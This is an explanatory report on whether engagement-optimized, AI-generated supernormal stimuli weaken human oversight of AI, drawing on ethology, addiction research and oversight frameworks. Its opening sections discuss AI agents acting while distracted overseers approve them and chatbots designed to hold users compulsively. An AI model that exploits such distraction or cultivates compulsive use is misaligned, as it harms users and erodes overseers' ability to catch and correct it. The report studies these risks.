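# AI-Generated Supernormal Stimuli and Human Oversight of AI

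## The question and the argument in outline

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural thing the response evolved for. The idea comes from the study of animal behavior, and writers have since applied it to candy bars, video games and AI chatbots. It matters for AI safety because most plans for keeping AI systems safe rely at some point on people to watch what the systems do and step in when something goes wrong. Companies tune AI products for engagement, meaning measured use such as watch time, clicks, messages sent or return visits. If that tuning produces supernormal stimuli, those people may have less attention, skill or inclination for oversight.

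In November 2025, Clad Labs, a startup out of the Y Combinator accelerator, released a program that put both activities on one screen. Developers used it to write software with an AI agent, which takes an instruction and then works through many steps alone. While the agent worked, they could scroll TikTok or Instagram, gamble on Stake or swipe through Tinder without leaving the program. It was a real product, though many people took it for a joke, as Bort reported in *Anthropic ups the infrastructure ante* (2025). In the launch post, Clad Labs' *Chad IDE → the first brainrot IDE*, the founders wrote that the agent's work left gaps of one to five minutes, which developers filled with their phones, often forgetting to come back. The program closed the entertainment when it was time to return. The founders estimated that this saved 15 minutes per hour, based on a survey and on watching early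 users, but said this was not a research study.

They may well have been right that a feed which switches itself off takes less time than a phone, but their figure measures only minutes, not how many mistakes are caught. The agent edits files and runs commands during the wait, and the developer may be the only person checking it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that somebody has to judge an agent's actions as they happen, because nobody can list all the possible actions in advance and reviewing the finished output does not reliably catch errors. If that is correct, watching the agent during the wait is part of the developer's job.

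### Four kinds of overseer

In this report, an overseer is anyone who monitors an AI system and can correct or stop it. Oversight capacity is the motivation, attention, skill, information and authority that overseers need to notice and correct what AI does wrong. The definition of an overseer covers four rather different parties.

The user who approves an agent's actions is the most exposed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this person has to get a task done while also policing the tool that does it. Agents request permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The user also often works alone, on the same device that delivers the entertainment.

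Paid evaluators judge an AI system's answers or test it for dangerous behavior. They have set working hours and an employer who can check their work, which gives them some protection. But their errors have wider effects than a user's, because developers train systems on such judgments.

The next part of the argument concerns institutions such as regulators, auditors and company boards. Videos may distract their staff, but an institution can assign a second reader or replace a distracted one. Institutions are probably more vulnerable to the volume of information they have to handle. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that the amount of information and complexity AI produces overwhelms governments as well as individuals, and that overloaded institutions govern AI badly, which increases the overload. Lahlou bases this argument on other people's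 research and does not measure the effect.

The voting public fits the definition most loosely, since no voter can halt a model. But voters influence who writes the rules and whether an agency gets the money to enforce them.

### What effective oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that a person's oversight reduces risk if and only if that person meets four conditions.

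- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, for example with a stop button that works or the right to overrule a recommendation.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through with it, which includes keeping their attention on the task.
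- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that gets in the way.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

A superstimulus would do its most direct damage to an overseer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The oversight then fails even though the controls work and the person means well. A phone within reach makes the job harder, because the dull task competes with the most absorbing material a company has been able to find. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of work, recommends making the overseer's task more stimulating.

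Epistemic access would then suffer, because a person who is looking elsewhere does not learn what the system did. Damage to intentions would be slower and harder to prove. Sterz and colleagues discuss "learned carelessness", in which people become less careful after a system has caused no trouble for a while. They say this may be a failure of self-control or a gradual change in what the person is trying to do. Something similar could happen to a user who has grown fond of a chatbot and does not want anyone to correct it.

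In the table where Sterz and colleagues match influences to conditions, exhaustion, motivation and automation bias (accepting a machine's output instead of checking it) each affect three of the conditions but not the fourth, causal power. A stop button works whether or not anyone is paying attention. A regulator's causal power is less secure because it comes from legislators, who answer to voters. A public that loses interest in AI could leave even a diligent regulator without the authority to act. Applying the scheme to regulators extends it beyond its original use, which concerns individual people in charge of particular high-risk systems.

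### How software learns what holds people

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and ranks the items accordingly. Suppose a video app has ten thousand clips it could show next. A model uses past behavior to estimate how likely this user is to finish each clip, press "like" or return tomorrow. The app combines these estimates into a score for each clip, shows the clip with the highest score, and uses the user's response to improve later predictions. When the score rewards watch time or return visits, this is called engagement optimization. Engineers don't need to know why a given clip holds people's attention. If exaggerated faces hold attention, the system ranks clips with exaggerated faces higher, and creators who want viewers make more of them.

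Developers use human feedback to train systems that write or draw. People judge a model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) attributes the mass appeal of AI-generated stories and pictures directly to this step, because the reward model is meant to capture what a user would like. The mechanism is plausible, but ratings don't measure how long people use a system. A rater who judges a single answer may well reward the one that solves the problem and lets the user leave. Still, training on ratings and training on time spent both push a system toward whatever produces the measured reaction, and neither directly measures a person's considered preference, meaning what they want on reflection.

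A recommender system can search only among items that somebody has already made, while a generative model can make new ones. In *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) expect that models will soon be able to produce content, read the user's response and adjust the next piece to that person, all within seconds. They call the result "digital heroin". Theirs is a position paper, and the comparison with a drug is a forecast.

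### The five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that AI-generated superstimuli threaten human oversight comes down to five claims:

1. People respond to some artificial stimuli more strongly than to natural ones, against their considered preferences.
2. Engagement optimization finds such stimuli, and generative AI widens the search.
3. Exposure causes loss of control or displaces time in many people.
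4. This lowers the will or ability to supervise AI among people whose supervision matters.
5. Institutions and safeguards do not make up the loss.

The argument depends heavily on the final clause of premise 1, because the worry is about responses that people would rather not have. Many artificial things, such as novels and concert pianos, are more attractive than anything in nature without being a problem. For premise 2 to hold, optimization must find stimuli that cause unwanted responses, and not just better entertainment.

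Premise 3 can be met by either loss of control or displaced time. Loss of control is close to a clinical notion and may turn out to affect few people. Displaced time is a much weaker condition, which an ordinary evening of entertainment at home can meet, but an hour that would otherwise have gone to television doesn't reduce AI oversight.

Premise 4 is about who is affected. Distracting a few hundred evaluators might affect oversight more than absorbing millions of viewers who would never have supervised anything. Mitchell and colleagues offer a rival explanation for falling oversight capacity, arguing that oversight itself degrades the overseer, with no entertainment involved. If they are right, capacity could fall even if premises 1 to 3 were false, so evidence of a fall would not by itself support the superstimulus argument.

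Premise 5 is the easiest for an optimist to dispute, because a company can rotate its reviewers, a law can limit addictive design, and software can do some of the checking.

The argument requires all five premises to be true, so moderate confidence in each gives rather low confidence in the whole. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. That is still high for a harm of this kind, and the weaker readings of the premises (some lost time, some loss of vigilance) are more likely to be true than the strong ones.

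### From candy bars to chatbots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, presented an early version of the first three premises in a March 2007 essay on superstimuli. He opened with video games, citing at least three players who had died after days without rest. His plainest example of a superstimulus was a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food our ancestors encountered. Taste was once a reasonably good guide to healthy food, but manufacturers created foods far outside the range where that was true. He attributed this to competition. A company that makes its game 5 percent more addictive may take half of a rival's customers, so companies face pressure to make products more addictive even after those products start to harm people. He also argued that willpower evolved for weaker temptations and takes effort even when it succeeds.

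Readers objected that people who know their weaknesses can arrange their lives around them. They can work somewhere without a candy machine, and one reader had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected that he wouldn't be able to stop. Others replied that the number of unhappy addicts suggests people misjudge how much self-control they have. The essay was about consumers and markets and did not discuss the supervision of AI.

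Later writers loosened the concept. A blog post, *The age of superstimuli* (2018), defined a superstimulus as a set of sensory inputs with a large effect on thought or behavior, "usually" because it amplifies something people evolved to respond to. Because of the "usually", almost anything compelling can qualify, so premise 1 is easier to satisfy but less informative. Writers then extended the concept from things to companionship. MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* asked whether people would retreat from difficult human relationships to AI companions. Mishra (2025), in *Irresistible by Design*, called chatbots perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet, because they offer endless patience and attention without the friction of a real person and adapt to each user during the conversation.

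Other writers made the link to oversight. Lahlou treats a population's overloaded attention as an obstacle to governing AI at all, and connects it to gradual disempowerment, the argument that people may lose influence step by step as AI replaces their labor and judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, citing early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

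Technical researchers have paid the subject very little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2022 to 2025 at the leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, over 2,000 were about AI safety and ten were about threats to cognition or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, and two on addiction. One is the "digital heroin" paper. The other, by Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), is about software that learns when to suggest a break, described in its title as a way to sustain long-term engagement.

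The count is rough because Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords such as "deskill" and "addictive" and could not check the matches by hand. They may have missed papers that describe the same problem in other words. They also looked mainly at technical venues, while several of the studies they cite on lost skills and dependence appeared in medical journals or at conferences on human-computer interaction. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true figure for 2025 would be a hundred, or about half a percent. Two of their explanations, which they present as their own perception, seem especially plausible. Encouraging people to use a product less reduces its traffic, and harm that builds up over many conversations is harder to detect than a single offensive answer.

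Evidence on the later premises is thin outside computer science too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a United Nations body, wrote in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that conversational systems designed for engagement can encourage overreliance. It also noted that how individual use of AI affects civic participation is poorly understood, and that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement.

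## Supernormal stimuli in animals and people

The first half of premise 1, that some artificial stimuli draw a stronger response than natural ones, began as a finding about animals. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), the Dutch biologist Tinbergen argued that animals acting on instinct react to a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignore the rest. Male sticklebacks attacked crude models with a red underside much more intensely than realistic models without one. Robins holding a territory attacked a tuft of red feathers but not a stuffed young robin with a brown breast. If an animal responds to so few features, an experimenter can build something that has them in a stronger form than anything in nature.

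### Gull chicks and a painted rod

A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. Its chicks peck at the bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported an experiment in which they showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looked very little like a gull.

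Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a closely related species on an island off Wales. In one experiment, 31 chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds and a flat card model of the parent's head 17.1 times. In another, with 22 chicks, the averages were 20.9 for the rod and 10.4 for the head. But in a further experiment with 22 chicks, they were 22.0 and 20.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect is real, but its size varies considerably with the circumstances. In the experiment with no clear difference, the chicks also saw several models that combined three of the rod's features, and they pecked at nearly everything. Ross-Smith suggests that the response reaches a ceiling once a model has enough of those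 features. That doesn't explain why the plain head, which had none of them, got almost as many pecks as the rod.

Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the head one at a time. White stripes raised the count from 10.4 to 17.1 and a red beak raised it to 13.9, although the increase for red alone was not statistically significant. A longer or thinner beak made almost no difference. The four gains added up to about 10.9 pecks, close to the rod's actual lead of 10.5. Tinbergen had called this kind of addition "heterogeneous summation" in 1948. Male grayling butterflies chase things that are dark, near and fluttering, and he could improve a pale, gliding model equally well by painting it dark or by making it flutter. A manufactured object can combine every such cue at full strength. But exaggerating a feature doesn't always help, since chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimeters thick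 and less at the thinnest and thickest ones.

Tinbergen's experiment on the red patch is more famous than the one with the rod, but its history is more complicated. In the original test, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. John Whitfield described what happened next in a 2009 news report for *Nature*, which Talpa reproduces in *The red spot*. In 1949, Tinbergen concluded that the chicks had grown used to the red patch because he had shown it much more often than the others. He compared red and black again, this time showing them equally often, and the chicks pecked more at red. He used this result to calculate a correction, which he applied to the old data. He explained this at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the corrected figures as if they were the original ones. Carel ten Cate of Leiden University discovered the discrepancies in data sheets that Tinbergen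 left behind when he moved to Oxford, according to Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate's.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran the experiment both ways. When they showed red too often, it was again not the favorite. When they showed all the colors equally often, red came first. So Tinbergen had guessed correctly about the chicks, although his later books misdescribed the evidence. Textbooks simplified it further. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* describes the red dot as necessary for pecking. Yet in a 1937 test that Tinbergen himself cited, two chicks pecked 66 times at a bill with the patch and 26 times at a bill without it. ten Cate's work concerns the patch and leaves the rod result standing, but it is a good reason to rely on recent peck counts and not on textbook drawings.

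### Oversized eggs

Peck counts measure how strongly an animal responds to one object at a time. Experiments on gulls' eggs tested which object an animal would choose, which is closer to the worry about people. In the 1950s and 1960s Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen's, made about two hundred dummy eggs and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared little about color or speckles. They ignored flat and square eggs beside the nest but went to great lengths to retrieve big eggs with rounded corners. Baerends and his colleague Rudolf Drent offered the dummies in pairs, with both eggs equally easy to reach, so convenience can't explain a preference for the larger one. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, considers this method a milestone in the study of behavior.

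An animal may also accept a poor substitute because it has nothing better. Tinbergen mentions a captive robin that mated with a dead companion, and explains that a strong enough drive makes an animal respond to almost anything with the minimum of the right features. The robin's behavior doesn't show that dead robins are more attractive than live ones. Similarly, a lonely person's attachment to a companion chatbot isn't enough by itself to show that the chatbot is a supernormal stimulus.

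### Why exaggeration works

One explanation comes from experiments on learning. Hanson (1959), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit with light of 550 nanometers, a yellowish green. Some of the birds also learned that pecking at a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560, brought no food. When Hanson tested the birds on a range of colors, those that had seen only the rewarded color pecked most at 550, but those that had learned the contrast pecked most at about 540, a color that had never earned them food. Their preference had shifted past the rewarded color, away from the unrewarded one, an effect psychologists call peak shift.

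A simple model shows how it can happen. Put the rewarded stimulus at x = 0 and the unrewarded one at x = −1. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at 0 and fades on both sides, exp(−x²/2). Non-reward creates a tendency to hold back, half as strong and centered on −1, which is 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2). The response is the first minus the second:

| x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
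|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 0.835 | 0.139 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

A small step to the right of 0 barely lowers the value in the first column, because that curve is flat at its top, but the tendency to hold back falls steeply there, so the net response rises. Setting its slope to zero gives x = 0.5·(x+1)·exp(−x−½), so x ≈ 0.29. The peak is about 6 percent higher than the response to the rewarded stimulus. By x = 0.6 the response is no longer higher than at 0. This is consistent with *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005), which describes peak shift as a "directional, but limited, preference". The model is flawed because subtraction can only lower the response, whereas Hanson's birds pecked faster at their new peak than untrained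 birds did at 550.

Peak shift depends on learning, and a newly hatched gull has learned very little. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed that natural selection can have the same effect if it acts in only one direction. If undersized eggs are less likely to hatch, birds that prefer larger eggs leave more young. There were no giant eggs, so no gull lost offspring by sitting on one, and selection never set an upper limit on the preference.

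Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of Exaggerated Male Traits by Female Aesthetic Senses*, found something similar in a computer simulation. They used small neural networks to represent females that have to recognize males of their own species. Over many generations, they selected networks that responded to the correct pattern but not to the wrong ones. When they showed these networks new patterns, some of these drew a stronger response than the correct one. These preferences were a by-product of selecting networks that could tell a few patterns apart, and they stayed hidden until a new pattern triggered them.

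This is probably also the best theoretical support for premise 2, because a system that searches widely enough may find such hidden preferences without anyone knowing they exist. But a network with a handful of units is far simpler than a brain, and a strong response is not necessarily harmful.

Besides having hidden preferences, animals may carry over a preference from another part of life, as when female fish favor red mates because red is the color of nutritious food. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the parent's bill seen from below, but when Ross-Smith tested a model of the underside of the head, it got no more pecks than the ordinary side view. Some evidence suggests instead that chicks take the rod for food such as a worm, in which case it isn't an exaggerated bill. Worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and striped, and chicks chose food items that shared these features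 with the rod. Earlier researchers had also noticed that chicks called out to model heads but kept fairly quiet while pecking at rods.

### Images built to excite the brain

Generative models let researchers search for the features to exaggerate, which Tinbergen had to guess. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) connected electrodes in the visual cortex of monkeys to an image generator that turned lists of numbers into pictures. They showed a batch of pictures and measured how fast a neuron fired at each one. They then kept the lists that had produced the strongest responses, mixed and altered them, and showed the next batch. After many rounds, they had images that often excited the neuron more than any of the photographs they tried. Some looked a little like faces or animals,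 and others like nothing in particular.

Researchers have since tried related methods on people. In *Human Brain Responses Are Modulated When Exposed to Optimized Natural Images or Synthetically Generated Images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used brain scans to build a model of how visual areas respond, then generated pictures to maximize the predicted response. In an area that responds to faces and another that responds to bodies, the generated pictures produced more activity than the best natural photographs. Pictures fitted to one person's brain also worked better on that person than pictures fitted to a group. In *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used a language model to select sentences predicted to strongly activate the brain's language areas, and the sentences did so in new participants.

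But those sentences were mostly odd and surprising, and there is no reason to think anyone would want to read a page of them. Activity in a visual or language area shows how strongly that area responds to what it receives, not whether the person wants more of it. Wanting depends on separate brain systems, which the discussion of addiction returns to. Ponce's monkeys earned juice for looking at the screen, so they were not choosing the pictures.

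Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring preference in *Brain-Computer Interface for Generating Personally Attractive Images*. Thirty people looked at artificial faces while electrodes on the scalp picked up signs of attraction, and a generator used these signals to make new faces for each person. The participants found these faces more attractive than matched control faces. A fair test of a supernormal stimulus would have compared the personalized faces with the most attractive real faces and let people decide how long to look. These studies show that a machine can use brain signals to personalize a stimulus, and in some cases make images that excite a brain area more than natural images do, but they don't show that people will give up anything for the result.

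### The extension to people

Deirdre Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard, has done the most to apply the idea to human life. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett (2010) covers food, sex, television, virtual pets and war, and argues that our instincts developed for life on the savannah ten thousand years ago. In *The Scientist*, she describes an experiment in which researchers put pointed caps on undersized male chickadees, and females preferred them to fitter males without caps. She writes that people find this funny until they notice the resemblance to their own lives.

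The resemblance is suggestive, but people differ from chickadees in important ways. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found peak shift in people too, though it didn't last. They taught volunteers to sort two very similar colors into categories and then tested them on a wider range. At first the volunteers' responses peaked beyond the trained color, as the pigeons' had. As the test went on, the peak disappeared, and the further a color lay in the right direction, the more consistently people responded to it. The early peak appeared in people who couldn't put the difference between the two colors into words. People seem to respond to similarity at first and then switch to a rule once they have one. A rule doesn't necessarily protect them from exaggeration, since "the greener the better" has no upper limit, but they can state it, argue about it and change it. Even gull chicks are less rigid than the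 old accounts suggest. In *How an Instinct is Learned*, Hailman (1969) concluded that experience strongly affects how their pecking develops.

Pornography looks like a strong case because the natural stimulus and the response are both obvious. It can exaggerate bodies and provide an endless supply of new partners. It is also private, free and available at any hour, but it lacks touch, smell and affection. The publisher of Barrett's book asks why some men choose pornography over actual women, but viewing figures can't show that they made that choice. Many viewers had no partner available on a given evening, so their situation is closer to the captive robin's than to that of the gull choosing between two eggs.

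Portraits offer a cleaner comparison. Costa and Corazza (2006) measured 776 artistic portraits and found that the eyes were larger and rounder, and the lips fuller, than in photographs of people of the same sex and age. Artists seem to exaggerate features that people find attractive, but people don't worry about being unable to stop looking at portraits.

### Whether the label explains anything

The main objection is that "superstimulus" can be an empty word, especially when writers define it as loosely as in *The age of superstimuli*. If someone scrolls through videos for four hours, calling the videos a superstimulus only repeats that the person kept scrolling. It's also easy to invent an ancestral stimulus afterward. One could say that television exaggerates company, or that novels exaggerate gossip. Writers also tend to pick the cases that go badly. Yong and Kanazawa, in *Why Evolutionary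 Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, observe that researchers often discuss technologies that clash with our evolved needs and seldom mention those that suit them.

The best reply is that the idea makes testable predictions as soon as someone names the natural stimulus, the response and the exaggerated feature. Strengthening the feature should strengthen the response, and removing it should weaken the response. That is how Ross-Smith found out that the white stripes mattered more than the rod's length. The reply works, but it means that the label has to be earned case by case, and the uncertainty over whether chicks see a bill or a worm shows that even the most famous example hasn't entirely earned it. Five tests would separate a supernormal stimulus from something that is merely new, cheap or well made:

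1. There is a natural stimulus and a response that evolved, or developed early in life, to deal with it.
2. The response grows as a particular feature goes beyond its natural range.
3. People prefer the artificial version even when both cost the same money and effort. This rules out things that are merely cheap or convenient.
4. The preference survives once the novelty has worn off.
5. The artificial version does not deliver what the response is for. A warm house passes the other tests easily enough, but it really does keep people warm.

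Premise 1 adds a further condition, that people would on reflection rather not respond as they do.

Sugar meets the tests fairly well. The natural stimulus is ripe fruit, the response is eating, and the taste for sweetness lasts a lifetime. Candy lacks much of what made fruit worth eating, and many people wish they ate less sugar. The second test is harder to meet, because our ancestors sometimes ate honey, which is about four-fifths sugar, more than most candy bars. But sweet things are now cheap, always at hand and mixed with fat and salt.

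Sweetness is not the only reason people overeat. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a clinic and eat as much as they liked, with two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on unprocessed food. The meals offered contained equal amounts of sugar, fat, salt and fiber. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, though they rated the two diets as equally pleasant. Something about the ultra-processed food other than its sugar content or pleasantness made them eat more.

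A novel fails an early test for a supernormal stimulus. Even if it can be called concentrated gossip, it isn't clear which feature an author should exaggerate to hold readers longer, and many people prefer quiet books to eventful ones. Most readers are also glad to have read it.

An individual clip in a short-video feed may well exaggerate something specific, such as a face, a laugh or a fight, and a researcher could test that by editing the clip. The feed itself is a way of delivering clips. It is free, takes one movement of the thumb and always has something new, so price, ease and novelty could explain its appeal without any exaggeration. To find out whether the selection of clips adds to that appeal, researchers would have to compare the feed with an equally large supply of clips in random order, using the same phone and the same gesture, and measure how long people watch and whether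 they regret it.

A feed that failed such a test could still take up more of people's time than they want. Premise 1 as written would then be false for feeds, but the worry about oversight would remain, because convenience and endless novelty can distract an overseer just as well as an exaggerated face can.

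## Behavioral addiction, habit and enjoyment

Many people call a feed addictive when it takes up more of their time than they want. Their use may instead be a habit, or a pleasure they only mildly regret. Premise 3 is about loss of control and displaced time, and everyday speech uses "addiction" for both, so these cases need to be kept apart. Doctors define behavioral addiction more narrowly, as impaired control over an activity that continues despite serious harm to the person.

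### What doctors count as addiction

The most fully developed official definition concerns video games. ICD-11's *6C51 Gaming disorder* (2026), an entry in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, lists three features: the person has impaired control over gaming, such as when to start and how long to play; gives gaming increasing priority over other interests and daily activities; and continues to play, or plays more, despite the harm it does. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a diagnosis also requires significant impairment in an important area of life, such as family or work, normally for at least 12 months. WHO adds that the disorder seems to affect only a small proportion of players.

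The American Psychiatric Association is more cautious. Its manual, DSM-5, recognizes gambling disorder but treats "Internet gaming disorder" as a condition that needs more research (Vasiliu, 2026, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*). *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine proposed criteria, of which a person must meet five within 12 months. The criteria include tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), lying about time spent and playing to escape a bad mood. Someone could meet five without meeting the one for loss of control, which ICD-11 requires. Neither manual lists an addiction to AI.

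The number of hours someone plays is a poor guide to addiction on its own. Suppose a man loses his job and plays video games ten hours a day until he finds another. Gaming has taken priority over everything else, but he has little else to do. If he stops the week he starts work, he probably never lost control, though nobody could have been sure of that while he was playing.

Habits can look like addiction too. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) repeats a story told by the psychologist Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Guthrie had always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done it again without noticing. Lighting that cigarette was a habit, but he presumably also craved cigarettes at other times, so his case is hard to classify.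 A developer who opens a video app whenever an AI agent starts working may be responding to a cue without any craving, and moving the app off the home screen might be enough to stop the habit.

People can also depend on a useful tool without losing control over their use of it. A programmer who can no longer meet deadlines without an AI assistant may become anxious and irritable when it goes down. She may well have lost skills, but she uses the assistant only for as long as the job takes.

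The hardest case is enjoyment that the person endorses. Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening, sleeps well and says he wouldn't give up a minute of it, but has stopped seeing his friends. On reflection he wants to continue, but the chatbot may have changed what he wants, in which case his answer doesn't settle whether there is a problem. Asking people what they want on reflection is still the best test available.

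### Wanting and liking

People sometimes can't stop doing something they no longer much enjoy. In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed an explanation that distinguishes liking, the pleasure of getting a reward, from "wanting", an urge that reminders of the reward can set off, even in someone who would rather not have it.

The idea came from experiments on rats. Like babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can see whether they like what they taste. When experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the relevant areas of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing anything of their own accord but still licked their lips at sugar. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats went after food more eagerly but did not like it more. Most researchers in the 1980s had thought that dopamine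 produced pleasure, so they had expected rats without it to stop enjoying sugar.

On this theory, addiction develops when repeated bouts of drug use make a vulnerable person's dopamine system more reactive. The brain associates the stronger reaction with whatever was present, such as a syringe or a particular street. Those cues later trigger bursts of wanting, which stress can intensify. Wanting grows even though the person's liking for the drug may stay the same or fall. The heightened reactivity can last for years, so a person may relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have ended, without expecting much pleasure.

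Some of the best evidence in people comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Some drugs for the disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and up to 45 percent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. So an overactive wanting system can make ordinary activities compulsive. But because the drugs act directly on that system, these cases provide little evidence of how strongly a video feed affects a healthy brain.

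Robinson and Berridge designed the theory to explain drug addiction. They now think that an activity alone can sensitize some people, because brain scans of compulsive gamblers, for example, show unusually strong reactions to gambling cues. But these scans can't show whether the strong reactions came before the gambling. Other researchers give more weight to habit, or to the relief that a drug brings from withdrawal and distress. Robinson and Berridge reply that people often relapse when they are not in distress, and that getting drugs takes more ingenuity than habit can explain. They are defending their own theory, but the distinction between wanting and liking has wide support.

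It is relevant to premise 1 because it describes one way a stimulus could draw a strong response that people don't endorse. An app's icon could trigger an urge to open the app even if the visits were no more enjoyable than before. The company could then infer very little from the number of visits about how much people enjoyed them.

### Unpredictable rewards

Feeds also resemble slot machines, in that nobody can tell which swipe will pay off. The usual explanation of their pull begins with prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In a simple model of learning, the expectation V moves part of the way toward each outcome r:

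new V = V + α(r − V)

Suppose a reward is worth 1, no reward is worth 0, α is 0.2 and V starts at 0. If the reward comes every time, V rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and eventually gets close to 1, where the reward is no longer a surprise and the error is almost 0. If the reward comes at random half the time, V hovers around 0.5, so every outcome continues to be a pleasant surprise or a disappointment, with an error of about 0.5 in either direction.

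On average, though, the surprises and disappointments cancel out, so prediction error alone doesn't explain why uncertainty would make something more attractive. Animal experiments suggest that uncertainty does have this effect. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue that predicts a reward half the time attracts rats more than one that predicts it every time. Uncertainty about food also makes rats react more strongly to amphetamine afterward. Robinson and Berridge think uncertainty can make the wanting system more reactive, somewhat as drugs do.

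People also keep scrolling for the simpler reason that when good clips are rare, a run of dull ones is no sign that the good ones have run out. If one clip in ten is good, the chance that the next five are all dull is 59 percent (0.9⁵). If half were good, the chance would be only 3 percent, and five dull clips in a row would be a sensible reason to stop. But unpredictable rewards can't be enough to cause addiction, since fishing and second-hand bookshops offer them too.

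Writers have applied the same idea to chatbots with less success. Vasiliu's review includes a hypothesis that chatbots become addictive because their answers are partly unpredictable. It also contrasts them with social media because a chatbot's response is guaranteed and immediate. Both descriptions can be correct, since the user knows that an answer will come but not how good it will be. But a theory that can attribute the appeal of chatbots to either certainty or uncertainty predicts very little. To test it, researchers would have to vary how predictable the answers are and measure how long people keep using the chatbot.

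The rat experiments contradict popular accounts, which often reduce all this to "dopamine hits", meaning small doses of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge note that even prominent addiction researchers occasionally slip into this language. Dopamine neurons often respond more to a learned cue than to the reward itself, and they do so for ordinary rewards such as food. If a phone notification triggers dopamine release, the phone's owner has learned what the sound means but isn't necessarily addicted.

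### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

Economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today increases demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Someone can have both without being ill. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used people's behavior to estimate how much of their screen time they would rather not have spent, which can't be determined from brain chemistry.

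Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use. The 1,933 people in the final analysis installed an Android app that recorded which program was on the screen every five seconds. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these programs.

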